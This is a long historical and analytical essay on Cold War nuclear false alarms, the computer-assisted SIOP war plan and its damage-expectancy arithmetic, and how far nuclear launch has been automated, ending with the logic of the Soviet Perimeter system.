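On 5 October 1960, days after the BMEWS station at Thule in Greenland began operating, the moon rose into its beams. Echoes appeared in the lower fan and, 20 minutes later, in the upper one, far too long a gap for a missile. NORAD's display went to alarm level five, the highest at the time. But the computer predicted no impacts, which it should have done if the echoes had come from missiles, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. Wainstein and colleagues record that SAC did the same. Ray does not say how long the judgement took, or whether anyone at NORAD remarked on the 20-minute gap.

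Popular accounts are more alarming. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes "a frantic flap" spreading over the continent and an engineer in New Jersey who was woken to hear the signals described by telephone. Wright (2015) writes in *The Moon and Nuclear War* that the radar signals indicated a massive attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Ray, an Air Force historian, had some reason to play the episode down, but he gives the specific evidence that led the staff to reject the alarm, and the more dramatic accounts do not contradict that evidence.

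Thule had no tracking radar that night. The Air Force had left it out of the first phase to stay within budget, and builders finished it only in July 1961. According to an online history, *BMEWS*, engineers fitted a separate device called the Moon Gater to reject echoes from the moon by changing the receiver's frequency every second and a half. An echo from a missile within range comes back in about 0.03 seconds, while an echo from the moon takes more than 2.5 seconds, by which time the receiver is tuned to another frequency.

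Other false alarms followed. Electrical noise from vehicles near the reflectors and from test equipment in the station looked like an echo in one fan, and NORAD's staff did not take these alarms very seriously. Satellites and their debris were harder to dismiss because they crossed both fans. By July 1961 the engineers had installed a filter for those too. Each repair dealt with one known cause, and the engineers learned of others when they set off new false alarms.

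### Simulated missiles, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a simulated mass Soviet attack as if it were real. The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats that story. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow passed into the live warning display. In March 1980, NORAD's commander, Hartinger, told the Air Force that four months of tests and analysis had not reproduced the failure (Hartinger 1980). He could not say whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

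A good simulation gives an officer little reason to doubt what is on the screen, so officers had to check other sources. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, within minutes they looked at the raw satellite data and contacted the early-warning radars, and neither showed an attack. Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* says the whole episode lasted six minutes. Ten interceptors took off from three bases, and the aircraft from which the President would command in a nuclear war took off without the President aboard. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the warning very probably false.

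Hart also asked why NORAD tested software on the computers it was using to watch for an attack. The command had recognised the danger and recommended a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money.

The best-known story about the November alarm may actually describe the one on 3 June 1980. Robert Gates, later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A third call cancelled the warning a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone the President. Gates heard this from Brzezinski and blamed exercise tapes, which fits November, but the hour and the jump in missile numbers fit June at least as well.

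### A 46-cent chip, June 1980

NORAD continuously sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In 1980 a 46-cent chip failed in the small computer that turned NORAD's results into messages. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s, so a count that left the main computer as 000 could reach SAC as 002 or 200.

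NORAD could not see this happening because its own screens received their data by another route and it had no display of what it was sending out. No program compared the finished message with the data that had gone into it. Even a crude check would have helped. If the main computer had sent the sum of each count's digits along with the count, a count of 000 would have carried a sum of 0, and a receiver that got 200 with a sum of 0 could have detected the change.

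An early sign of the fault appeared on 28 May and lasted six seconds. SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter. Nobody had time to respond, but NORAD began to investigate.

The longer alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, when SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. The count soon jumped to 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Within two minutes SAC still ordered its bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because bombers that waited for certainty might not take off in time. Six minutes after the alarm began, SAC's screen showed 2,020 more missiles, supposedly detected by the BMEWS radars. After 12 minutes the Pentagon's screen showed 200, and shortly afterwards 220 intercontinental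 missiles that had apparently all landed.

Hart and Goldwater write that the command posts rejected the data because no sensor had detected a missile, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The missing sensor reports were easy to notice because they should have appeared on the same boards as the false totals. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

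Ending the alarm took much longer. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference largely to make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. But a conference at that level had its own checklist, and Pacific Command followed it by preparing its airborne command post for flight. The aircraft took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. SAC stood its crews down 33 minutes after the first false display.

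NORAD then installed a software trap to catch the error and ran its computers in the same arrangement as before, hoping to reproduce it. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap did not work. False missiles again appeared at SAC, and the crews started their engines. NORAD reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes.

Investigators agreed that the chip was to blame, but they never established why it had failed. Several laboratories examined tarnish on its pins and ruled it out as the cause. In July, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected circuit to fail again in tests. Engineers could not fully explain what the computer had done, even though it was a conventional machine running written rules.

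### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

The Soviet case is less well documented. The government published no inquiry, and most of the detail comes from interviews that Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, gave years later.

On the night of 25–26 September 1983, Petrov, a lieutenant colonel, was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, a new system of infrared satellites. The satellites watched American missile fields at a shallow angle so that a rising plume would stand out against the darkness of space. Shortly after midnight, the computer reported the launch of one American missile, then four more, and rated the information highly reliable. The usual explanation for the false alarm is that sunlight reflected from high clouds reached a satellite at an angle the designers had not allowed for.

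Petrov told his superiors within about five minutes that the alarm was false. He reasoned that the United States would begin a war with hundreds of missiles, because five would do little damage and provoke full retaliation. He also distrusted the system, which was new and, he thought, had gone into service too early, and the staff watching the satellite's pictures could see no plume. Ground radars could not yet check the warning, because any missiles would still have been below their horizon. About 15 minutes later, the radars had still detected nothing, which confirmed his judgement. He later said he had been at most 50 percent sure at the time.

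Petrov's argument about numbers was sound but not conclusive. A warning of only five missiles was more likely to come from a faulty satellite than from an American attack, but a real attack could have opened with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts. He also wasn't deciding whether to launch. He reported to commanders who also had radar, so nobody can know what would have happened if he had reported the alarm as genuine. Still, his evidence was the weakest of the four cases, because he had to decide before an independent sensor could confirm or contradict the satellites.

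### Repairs after 1980

The American repairs concentrated on the path between the main computers and the other command posts. NORAD added programs that followed each message through its preparation and checked that the output matched the input. It installed a display of what it was sending and an alarm that sounded if a real attack message went out. It also changed the routine line checks, which had looked like attack warnings with the numbers set to zero. Air Force Communications Command audited more than 400 circuits with over 3,000 wires and corrected the wiring errors it found.

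Staff procedures also changed. The command posts kept voice circuits open continuously so that they could compare displays immediately. SAC had previously put its crews on alert at any sign of attack. Budura records a new rule under which SAC would wait until NORAD reported at least medium confidence, or until SAC received a report directly from a satellite or coastal radar. This made needless alerts less likely, but it could leave the bombers less time to escape.

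NORAD also got its separate test centre, for $16 million. Approval took less than two months, compared with the usual 12 to 18 for such a purchase. The computers the centre was meant to protect had come into use in 1979, after eleven years of work. GAO found no evidence that the government's rules for buying computers had caused the false alarms. But the earlier refusal to pay for a test machine had left NORAD testing on the live system in November 1979.

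The repairs seem to have worked, at least in limiting the response to failures. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair wrote in the early 1990s that the warning system had continued to fail after 1980 but that the failures had not set off alerts.

### What the failures prove

People rejected all four alarms before anyone did anything irreversible. The dispute is over how far that should reassure anyone.

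Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents no matter how careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before people can intervene. The June alarms at NORAD, whose system had 84 computers and over 10 million software instructions, fit this theory well. A routine line check turned into an attack warning. A conference called to end the alarm led to an aircraft taking off, and the search for the fault put the bomber crews on alert again.

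Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that the same errors could have had worse results if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis. He also thought officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes because that spared them from asking whether they had designed the system badly.

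Brown answered that the Department of Defense expected such errors and so had built human safeguards into the system. He wrote that there was "no chance" that ambiguous computer data would lead to an irreversible action. Hart and Goldwater agreed that the United States had come nowhere near launching a nuclear war. They pointed out that starting a bomber's engines is a long way from sending it to attack, and that only senior leaders could order the steps in between. They also found that no missile attack conference had ever taken place, which a commentator on the defence website Warrior Maven still cites as evidence that claims of a near miss are greatly exaggerated. But in 1985 GAO told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

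Perrow and Sagan make the stronger case that the errors will recur, and their opponents largely concede the point. Brown warned Carter that an unrelated malfunction might cause another false alert, and Hart and Goldwater wrote that false alerts would happen again. The senators are more convincing about how close the June alarms came to war, because no sensor detected an attack, the displays contradicted one another, and SAC's precautions were easy to reverse.

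Four successes are weak evidence of how often people would catch a more convincing error. If people missed one serious false alarm in ten, they would still catch four in a row about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The hundreds of lesser alarms that officers dismissed are somewhat reassuring, but most of those were easier to judge.

Each success also depended on information the fault had not affected, or on the false attack looking implausible. In November 1979 the simulated attack was realistic, so the separate sensor data mattered most. The coincidence Sagan describes would have made those data harder to interpret. It was plausible, because a Soviet training launch in March 1980 led to a threat assessment conference by itself, eleven weeks before the chip failed.

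Wainstein and colleagues explain that SAC could send up its bombers on a doubtful warning and call them back, but it could not recall a missile. A policy of launch on warning therefore loses much of the protection that Brown and the senators relied on.

False alarms can also do harm when nobody overreacts. Brown worried that repeated false alarms might cause officers to ignore a real attack. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the command posts had identified the June data as false, and asked whether the controllers could have handled a real attack that began during that confusion.

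The American repairs did not cover the Soviet side. After the November alarm the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the error was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and the American government replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. In June 1980 reporters asked whether Soviet officers might raise their own alert if they saw American forces go on alert. An unnamed defence official would not rule it out, and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

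## How did computers come to write the nuclear war plan?

A President who believed one of these warnings would have had minutes to choose among options that planners had prepared in peacetime. From 1960 the planners combined their work in the Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which assigned the nuclear forces of the Air Force, Navy and Army to one attack on the Soviet Union, China and their allies.

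### Why one plan, and why in Omaha

In the late 1950s the American nuclear stockpile grew quickly, and several commands acquired nuclear weapons and chose their own targets, so some targets were on more than one list. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) recounts that conferences to remove the duplicates failed. In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed one target list and one plan, with attacks "pre-planned for automatic execution to the maximum extent possible". He seems to have meant that crews would follow instructions they already held, since he wanted to rely as little as possible on communications after the war began.

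The Navy feared that a single plan would put its new Polaris missile submarines under SAC. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Glenn Kent recalls advising the Air Force to drop its demand for control of the submarines and settle for a joint planning staff, led by SAC's commander with an admiral as his deputy. President Eisenhower approved much the same arrangement in August 1960.

Strategic Air Command's (SAC's) computers helped it win the job of drawing up the nuclear war plan. The Air Force argued that whoever drew up the target list needed powerful computers close at hand, and Defense Secretary Thomas Gates apparently saw SAC's machines as a significant reason to put the planners at its headquarters near Omaha, Nebraska. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, became director of the new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff. The staff had 146 members from the Air Force, 41 from the Navy,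 10 from the Army and 3 from the Marines, according to a paper circulated by Rear Admiral Paul Blackburn.

Targeting was a plausible job for a computer. Clinard explained in *Developments in Air Targeting* that worldwide targeting meant handling massive quantities of data, which took either many people or machines. Another article in the series, with the same title, describes the Air Battle Model, a program that constantly ran tests to compare different sets of targets.

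### From a list to a timetable

Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) describes how the planners built their second plan, SIOP-63, which took effect in August 1962. They started with an inventory of about 12,000 installations, put those of strategic importance on computer tape, and gave each of these a relative value.

A computer then grouped neighbouring installations into "target islands" and searched for the smallest number of aim points that would do the required damage. A runway, a fuel depot and a headquarters a mile or two apart might need only one aim point. The planners called each aim point a "desired ground zero" and tentatively assigned it a weapon.

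Planners next matched actual bombers and missiles to aim points. A planner chose an aircraft, took an aim point from the priority list, studied the air defences and sketched a route. He then lowered the estimated chance of success to account for each thing that might go wrong. If the result was too low, he tried to improve the route or gave the target to another aircraft. The plan had 1,712 aircraft, and a single aircraft could have different targets under different attack options. This stage ran from 10 January to 19 April 1962.

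The staff recorded each flight's weapon, target, refuelling, route and arrival time on punched cards. The commands that owned the aircraft worked out detailed flight plans and sent them back. A computer then checked the plans for timing conflicts, because a nuclear explosion can destroy a friendly bomber or missile nearby, which planners call fratricide. With 1,712 aircraft, there are about 1.46 million pairs. Most would never come near each other, but the computer had to find those that would, and moving one aircraft to avoid a second may create a conflict with a third.

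The finished product was a set of strike timing sheets, one for each flight. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) suggests that the first SIOP was essentially a stack of these sheets.

Planners also wanted to simulate how the plan would turn out. For SIOP-62, the first plan, Power ordered a hand game, with opposing teams under a control group, and a computer game that used random events. In August 1961 the Navy sent over the results of its own simulation. Power rejected its assumptions and complained that civilian organisations had seen secret material while working on it. He stopped his staff's hand games and had their records destroyed. The remaining computer study was much more limited than the original project. It examined how many American weapons an enemy attack would destroy before launch, and found that such an attack mattered more than any other cause of pre-launch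 losses.

Two reviews in late 1960 suggested that computers played a small part in producing the first plan. In October a Navy investigation concluded that SAC used them for less than 5 per cent of its targeting work. The Navy was SAC's rival and had reason to belittle its machines. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, had less reason to do so, but he reached a similar view after three days of briefings that November. He wrote in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the briefers had stressed the objectivity of the method and its extensive use of machine calculation. But he found that so many steps depended on judgement that the machine results appeared to be "of very secondary importance". For two very important parts of the plan, the staff ran the calculation and then redid the work by judgement.

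Computers did more for SIOP-63, storing the target data, locating aim points and resolving the timing conflicts. Footage held by CriticalPast shows SAC officers activating a new IBM 7090 in 1962. Officers still chose the values, the routes and most of the assumptions.

### How a percentage sets the size of a force

The central number in the plan was damage expectancy. For a missile with invented chances of 0.9 of surviving until launch, 0.8 of working, 0.9 of penetrating the defences and 0.85 of destroying the target if it arrives, it is

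DE = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.85 ≈ 0.55

Two such missiles, if independent, give 1 − (1 − 0.55)² ≈ 0.80. In general, if one weapon has damage expectancy p, the number n needed to reach a required level D is

n ≥ log(1 − D) / log(1 − p)

rounded up to a whole weapon.

| Required damage expectancy | Weapons per target | Weapons for 1,000 such targets |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 2,000 |
| 90% | 3 | 3,000 |
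| 95% | 4 | 4,000 |
| 99% | 6 | 6,000 |

The guidance for the first SIOP called for a 90 per cent probability of severe damage to Soviet and Chinese nuclear forces. By June 1964 the requirement for the top-priority nuclear targets was 95 per cent, according to the National Security Archive's *US Nuclear War Plan Option Sought Destruction China Soviet Union Viable Societies* (2018). By this arithmetic, the increase from 90 to 95 per cent required a fourth weapon for every target.

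Robert McNamara, the new Defense Secretary, heard about this effect when he visited Omaha in February 1961. Herbert York, the Pentagon's director of research, told him that lowering the requirement from 90 to 70 per cent would halve the force, while raising it to 99 per cent would double it. Before rounding, the formula gives nearly the same ratios, log(0.3)/log(0.1) ≈ 0.52 and log(0.01)/log(0.1) = 2. Neither ratio depends on p, so York's point would hold however good or bad the weapons were.

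High requirements also meant that many more weapons would explode than were needed to destroy the targets. McNamara noticed that if planners sent four weapons to make sure one arrived, several would probably get through, with what he called "fantastic" fallout. In the example above, where each missile has a 0.65 chance of arriving, an average of 2.6 out of four would arrive. When McNamara asked how many weapons the method would assign to a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had destroyed with one 22-kiloton bomb, the answer was three weapons of 80 kilotons each.

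The arithmetic also assumed that weapons would fail independently, just as the two-sensor rule in missile warning assumes that sensors err independently. Burr notes that planners would assign several missiles or bombs of the same type to one target. If the 0.8 reliability figure reflected a design flaw that all of them shared, two missiles would have a 0.72 probability of destroying the target instead of 0.80, and no number of missiles could raise it above 0.80. A planner who saw a shortfall would add more weapons, but they could not remove it.

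Eisenhower told an aide that the plan "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". According to the historian David Rosenberg, whom Burr cites, Eisenhower had realised that the SIOP might keep generating demands for more weapons instead of controlling nuclear planning.

### Why the plan left out fire

Planners counted damage from blast, the pressure wave, and ignored fire, even though fire had done so much of the damage at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Lynn Eden's *Whole World on Fire* asks why. In a passage quoted in the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Lynn Eden's book offers hot lessons from Cold War*, she writes that a nuclear firestorm would reach two to five times farther than blast damage. It would therefore cover 4 to 25 times as much area. She concludes that the government underestimated the damage its weapons would do and built far more of them than its war plans needed.

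Eden attributes the omission to how organisations build knowledge. The military and its outside experts had learned to predict blast, so they put more work into it and their predictions improved. They did not develop the same ability for fire. In time, fire seemed unpredictable by nature, unlike blast, although the difference partly reflected where the effort had gone.

Physics Today's review of Eden's *Whole World on Fire* argues that planners had no reliable way to calculate mass fires until the 1980s, and finds no conspiracy to hide them. This is a fair but partial defence of the early planners, because leaving fire out amounted to estimating its damage at zero, and senior people said at the time that this was wrong. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, complained that the damage criteria ignored heat and radiation. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific,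 and Kistiakowsky made similar complaints. The review's argument also doesn't explain why fire was still left out once it could be calculated. According to the publisher's summary of the book, fire predictions nearly entered war planning in the early 1990s but did not.

However, her claim about surplus warheads is probably too broad. Fire does not help a missile survive, work or get past the defences. In the worked example, even if every missile that arrived destroyed its target, an isolated target would still need three missiles for a 90 per cent chance of destruction. Counting fire damage would save warheads where one large fire covered several aim points, as in a city, but would save few against a buried missile silo.

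The omission affected what leaders knew about the plan's consequences as well as its cost. In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs estimated that a full-force strike would kill about 108 million of the Soviet Union's 217 million people, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). Burr warns that the target planners' casualty estimates seriously understated the effects of fire.

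Planners considered fallout, but with limited effect. The guidance for SIOP-63 set maximum radiation doses for friendly, neutral and Soviet-allied countries near the targets. Planners used smaller weapons and exploded them at higher altitudes, yet under some conditions the plan still exceeded the limits. The Joint Chiefs approved it and asked the staff to keep trying to meet them. Burr thinks the damage requirements may have taken priority. If so, planners had chosen destroying targets over sparing neighbouring populations before any President faced that choice.

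### The President's options

SIOP-62 had 16 options, but they differed only in how much warning the forces had received. Option 1 launched the forces already on alert, and option 16 allowed 28 hours to launch everything. When General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked whether the United States could leave out China if China was not fighting, Power reportedly replied that he hoped nobody would think of doing that, because it would "really screw up the plan".

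McNamara wanted more choice, and SIOP-63 offered five options. They combined attacks on three groups of targets: nuclear forces, other military targets away from cities, and military and industrial targets in cities. After warning of an attack, the President could strike the first group alone, the first two, or all three. He could also strike the first group or the first two before an expected Soviet attack. In principle, he could spare China or any Soviet ally under each option.

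According to SAC's history, the plan offered as many as 4,000 courses of action, while an insider whom Burr quotes dismissed it as "five choices for massive retaliation". Both descriptions can be true, since twelve yes-or-no settings, such as whether to spare a particular country, give 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and every one of them could still be an enormous attack. Richard Nixon was the first President to ask the Pentagon directly for limited options, which became available only in the late 1970s and early 1980s.

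The National Security Archive's *US Nuclear Weapons Posture During Cold War* (2020) attributes part of the problem to a lack of civilian oversight of the officers who turned presidential guidance into targets. Secrecy and technical difficulty made oversight harder. According to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Strategic Command Force Structure Studies* (2001), very few people in the White House or Congress had read the SIOP, and even fewer understood the method behind it. Los Alamos, which designs nuclear weapons, produced a primer, *Nuclear Targeting Terms for Engineers and Scientists*, because its own staff might not know the vocabulary.

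### Planning during the war

The staff had produced the first SIOP in four months. SIOP-63 took about eight months from the arrival of guidance to the final briefing, even with longer working days. After that, planners mostly revised the existing plan. An official history by the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff covers four versions between January 1975 and September 1978, or about one a year.

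Early planners prepared for surprises by storing alternatives in the plans. Most missiles had two targets, and commanders could recall bombers or redirect later waves before ordering them to attack. These alternatives did not cover targets that nobody had listed. Colonel Richard Walker, an Air Force officer who studied targeting, suggested that changes in American strategy, the arsenal and the enemy's targets might have created a gap between theory and practice. He called for better command and communications so that the forces could be retargeted quickly, and for more reliable intelligence on the targets.

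In the late 1980s DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, took up this problem in its Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, one of several military AI programmes of the decade. The experiment aimed to retarget nuclear forces during a war. A planning system had to survive attack, which a large staff at a known headquarters in Nebraska might not. It also had to adapt the plan to what had happened since the fighting began.

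Such a system would have to repeat most of the work described above with worse information. It would need to establish which weapons had survived and which targets remained, match weapons to targets, check the timing for fratricide and send new instructions to the crews. Software could speed up the matching and the timing checks, but it could do much less about missing reports or broken links. Vice Admiral Edward Parker, the planning staff's first deputy director, already doubted that communications would hold up under nuclear attack and preferred to trust commanders in the field.

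It is unclear how much of DARPA's work reached the forces, but U.S. Strategic Command, which succeeded SAC in the 1990s, pursued the same aim after the experiment ended. *Operational Requirements Documents for USSTRATCOM Strategic War Planning System* lists requirements for adaptive planning separately from those for deliberate planning, which is done slowly in peacetime. Strategic Command also wanted the system to work from mobile as well as fixed sites, which would help it survive.

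The latest successor is still in development. HigherGov's *Strategic Mission Planning & Execution System (SMPES)* describes an Air Force programme that merges six separately managed planning systems and covers deliberate, adaptive and crisis planning. The budget request for 2026 was $75.2 million. Saltini and colleagues expect AI tools to generate, compare and re-rank strike options continuously as intelligence arrives, with officers reviewing the changes before anyone acts on them. They infer much of this from public documents because the details are classified.

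### Did the software already shape the decision?

Parasuraman and colleagues count a machine as taking over part of a decision when it narrows the alternatives, even if a person makes the final choice. Saltini and colleagues describe software in today's command centres that quickly presents leaders with options and their consequences. The SIOP did something similar more slowly. A President chose from a short menu of options, and earlier calculations had fixed what each one would destroy.

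Those calculations also favoured large attacks, because adding a weapon always raised the expected damage and leaving out a target always lowered it. The planning staff argued on these grounds that excluding any category of targets would make the plan less effective. The formula had no term for sparing lives or ending the war sooner, so restraint could only lower the total.

The computers were not to blame for this. Kistiakowsky found that the first SIOP refined and combined SAC's earlier war plans, so the preference for massive attack was older than the software. The Joint Chiefs wrote the damage requirements, Eisenhower approved the concept behind them, and officers overrode the computers' results when they disagreed with them. A staff with desk calculators and the same formula would probably have produced much the same plan, but later. The computers mainly made a very complicated plan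 feasible, and once it existed, even a small change required months of recalculation.

Critics identified the main faults, such as the excessive damage requirements and the neglect of fire, before the first SIOP took effect in April 1961. They could do so because the plan's assumptions were few and could be stated. It also helped that Kistiakowsky went to Omaha months before the plan took effect, with a letter from Eisenhower that obliged Power to cooperate. If software proposed new options during a crisis, nobody could review them this way before the President had to choose, so reviewers would have to find the faults in the software's assumptions before the crisis.

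## How much of a nuclear launch has been automated, and did any state hand over the decision?

Several more machines operate between the President's choice of an option and the explosion of a weapon, and engineers designed some of them to stop people from using a weapon without authorization. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents it from detonating without the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The United States began fitting PALs in the early 1960s, first to weapons in Europe that allied forces would have delivered in a war. A PAL counts as automation because it does a job that a guard could do. Bribes and threats don't work on it, but it also can't make exceptions, so the weapon can't be used if the code never arrives.

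According to Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Soviet weapons at first had no such locks. Officers compared a code in the order with one that the General Staff, the military high command, had distributed in advance. Later, designers made the launch systems physically incapable of carrying out an order in peacetime. They aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as likely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

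American land-based missiles also require votes. Two officers in an underground launch centre must turn their keys together to cast one vote, and a launch normally needs votes from two of the five centres that share a group of missiles. Let q be the chance that a given crew would vote to launch without a valid order during some period. If the crews act independently, the chance that at least two of the five would do so is about

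10q²

With q at 1 in 1,000, the chance is 1 in 100,000. If one vote were enough, it would be about 1 in 200. Requiring all five votes would make a mutiny even harder, but it would also make retaliation unlikely. If each centre had an even chance of surviving an attack, at least two would survive 81 per cent of the time, and all five only 3 per cent.

Votes protect against a rogue crew, but a forged order could deceive all five crews at once. The authentication code guards against forgery. The crews also do not hold the unlock code, so they could not launch without an order even if they all agreed to. These devices reduce the number of people who can start a launch and move control from the crews to whoever holds the codes.

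### Steering without a crew

Once a missile's engines light, a computer does all the steering. Accelerometers measure the push of the engines, and gyroscopes keep track of direction. The computer adds the calculated pull of gravity to get the total acceleration a, then works out the velocity v and position x:

v(t) = v₀ + ∫ a dt

x(t) = x₀ + ∫ v dt

The guidance system compares the missile's velocity with the velocity that would carry the warhead from its present position to the target, and steers to remove the difference. When the two match, it cuts off the thrust. The warhead then coasts for most of its flight. An error of one metre a second at cut-off, multiplied by half an hour of coasting, comes to 1.8 kilometres. The miss would be larger if the error were in the missile's forward speed, because a faster missile also stays up longer.

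Missile guidance is fully automated, yet few people would say that the guidance computer decides to attack anyone, because planners chose the target and the computer cannot choose another. The amount of automation in a launch is therefore a poor measure of human control. A permissive action link (PAL), the lock on a nuclear weapon, adds a condition that a person must meet, while a guidance computer takes over a task after people have made the important choice.

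### Launch on warning

The decision to launch is a harder case. Launch on warning means launching nuclear forces on sensor evidence of an attack, before any warheads have exploded. It is meant to get missiles out of their silos before they are destroyed, since the attacker knows where the silos are.

Critics object that such a decision is effectively automatic. Computers produce the evidence, planners wrote the options years earlier, and in Blair's timeline the President has about seven minutes. If a President would approve a launch whenever the display showed a large attack, wiring the display directly to the missiles would give the same result. A person adds a safeguard only by sometimes deciding differently than that automatic system would.

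Defenders of the present arrangement reply that the President may wait. No law or machine compels a launch, and submarines at sea could retaliate after the silos were gone. How good this reply is depends on what waiting costs. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, L the harm from losing the silo missiles by waiting, and C the harm from starting a nuclear war by mistake. Launching on warning has the better expected result only if

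pL > (1 − p)C

In the earlier example of two independent sensors, p was 10 in 11 during a severe crisis, so launching would make sense only if C were less than ten times L. On an ordinary day p was 1 in 100, and L would have to be more than 99 times C. For a country whose submarines could devastate the attacker anyway, L is probably much smaller than C. Strategists who think the silo missiles could destroy weapons the attacker has held back would put L higher.

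So the reply is right that the President has a real alternative, and usually a better one. It is less convincing about what a frightened person would do after a thirty-second briefing. It also depends on someone with authority surviving the wait and still being able to reach the forces.

The Soviet Union built its command system largely around this last problem. Podvig writes that its planners considered launch on warning in the late 1960s and rejected it in favour of retaliating after an attack. One reason was that the Soviet Union had no radars far forward of its territory, so even a good warning system would leave its leaders too little time. Planners also expected enough weapons to survive. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive, but that they could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

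Under this procedure, an alarm led to a conference call that probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they could send a "preliminary command", which connected the launch system but did not launch anything. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even after that, the leaders could decide not to respond, for example if a single missile seemed to be an accident. If Petrov had passed on the 1983 alarm as genuine and this procedure had been followed, the alarm would have led at most to a preliminary command before any explosions.

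In the early 1980s the Soviet Union moved towards launching while an attack was still under way. Engineers hardened the missiles so they could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos, but the launch order would still wait for the first explosions. English translations often render the Russian term for this practice as "launch on warning", which may explain some of the disagreement about Soviet policy. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarise interviews that a Pentagon contractor conducted with Soviet officers and officials. According to their summary, Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin forbade even discussing launch on warning, but defence leaders later gave it more emphasis.

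Podvig accepts that the system could technically have launched on warning alone. Russia's published doctrine now mentions the option. The 2020 version allows nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version also allows it on reliable data of a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects Russia may have made these statements partly to keep an attacker uncertain, since its geography has not changed.

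### Perimeter, step by step

Soviet leaders who waited for explosions before ordering retaliation risked decapitation, an attack that kills the people who could give the order. Perimeter was meant to ensure that an order could still reach the missiles. Colonel Valery Yarynich, a communications specialist, helped develop it, and West Hawaii Today (2012) credits him with perfecting a troubled, "partially automatic" system. Podvig's account of Soviet command procedures relies heavily on a book Yarynich later wrote.

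People switch the system on. In Podvig's account, the preliminary command authorizes at least one reserve command post to order a launch if certain conditions are met. Because the command is not yet a launch order, leaders could send it on evidence too weak to justify an attack.

The system then checks for signs of nuclear explosions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) list radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors in *Out of the Loop*, and Burr and Savranskaya summarise interviews that also mention light sensors. Using several kinds makes sense because an earthquake, for example, shakes the ground but does not release radiation. American warning uses both infrared and radar for the same reason.

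The system would then check its link to the General Staff. If the link still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for some time, probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system would shut down, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. If the link had failed, launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker, who might be a minister sent there during the crisis or a 25-year-old junior officer.

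If the duty crew chose to retaliate, they would launch command rockets. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast the launch order directly to missile silos, bypassing the headquarters in between. *The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a test on 13 November 1984. A rocket took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile rose from its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites recorded the launch, but it seemed ordinary. Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985.

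The logic is short enough to write down. Let A mean that the leaders have sent the preliminary command, E that the sensors have detected nuclear explosions, C that contact with the General Staff survives, and H that the duty crew decides to launch. Perimeter sends its order only if

A and E and (not C) and H

A version without people in the bunker would leave out H. Leaving out A as well would produce a machine that was always armed.

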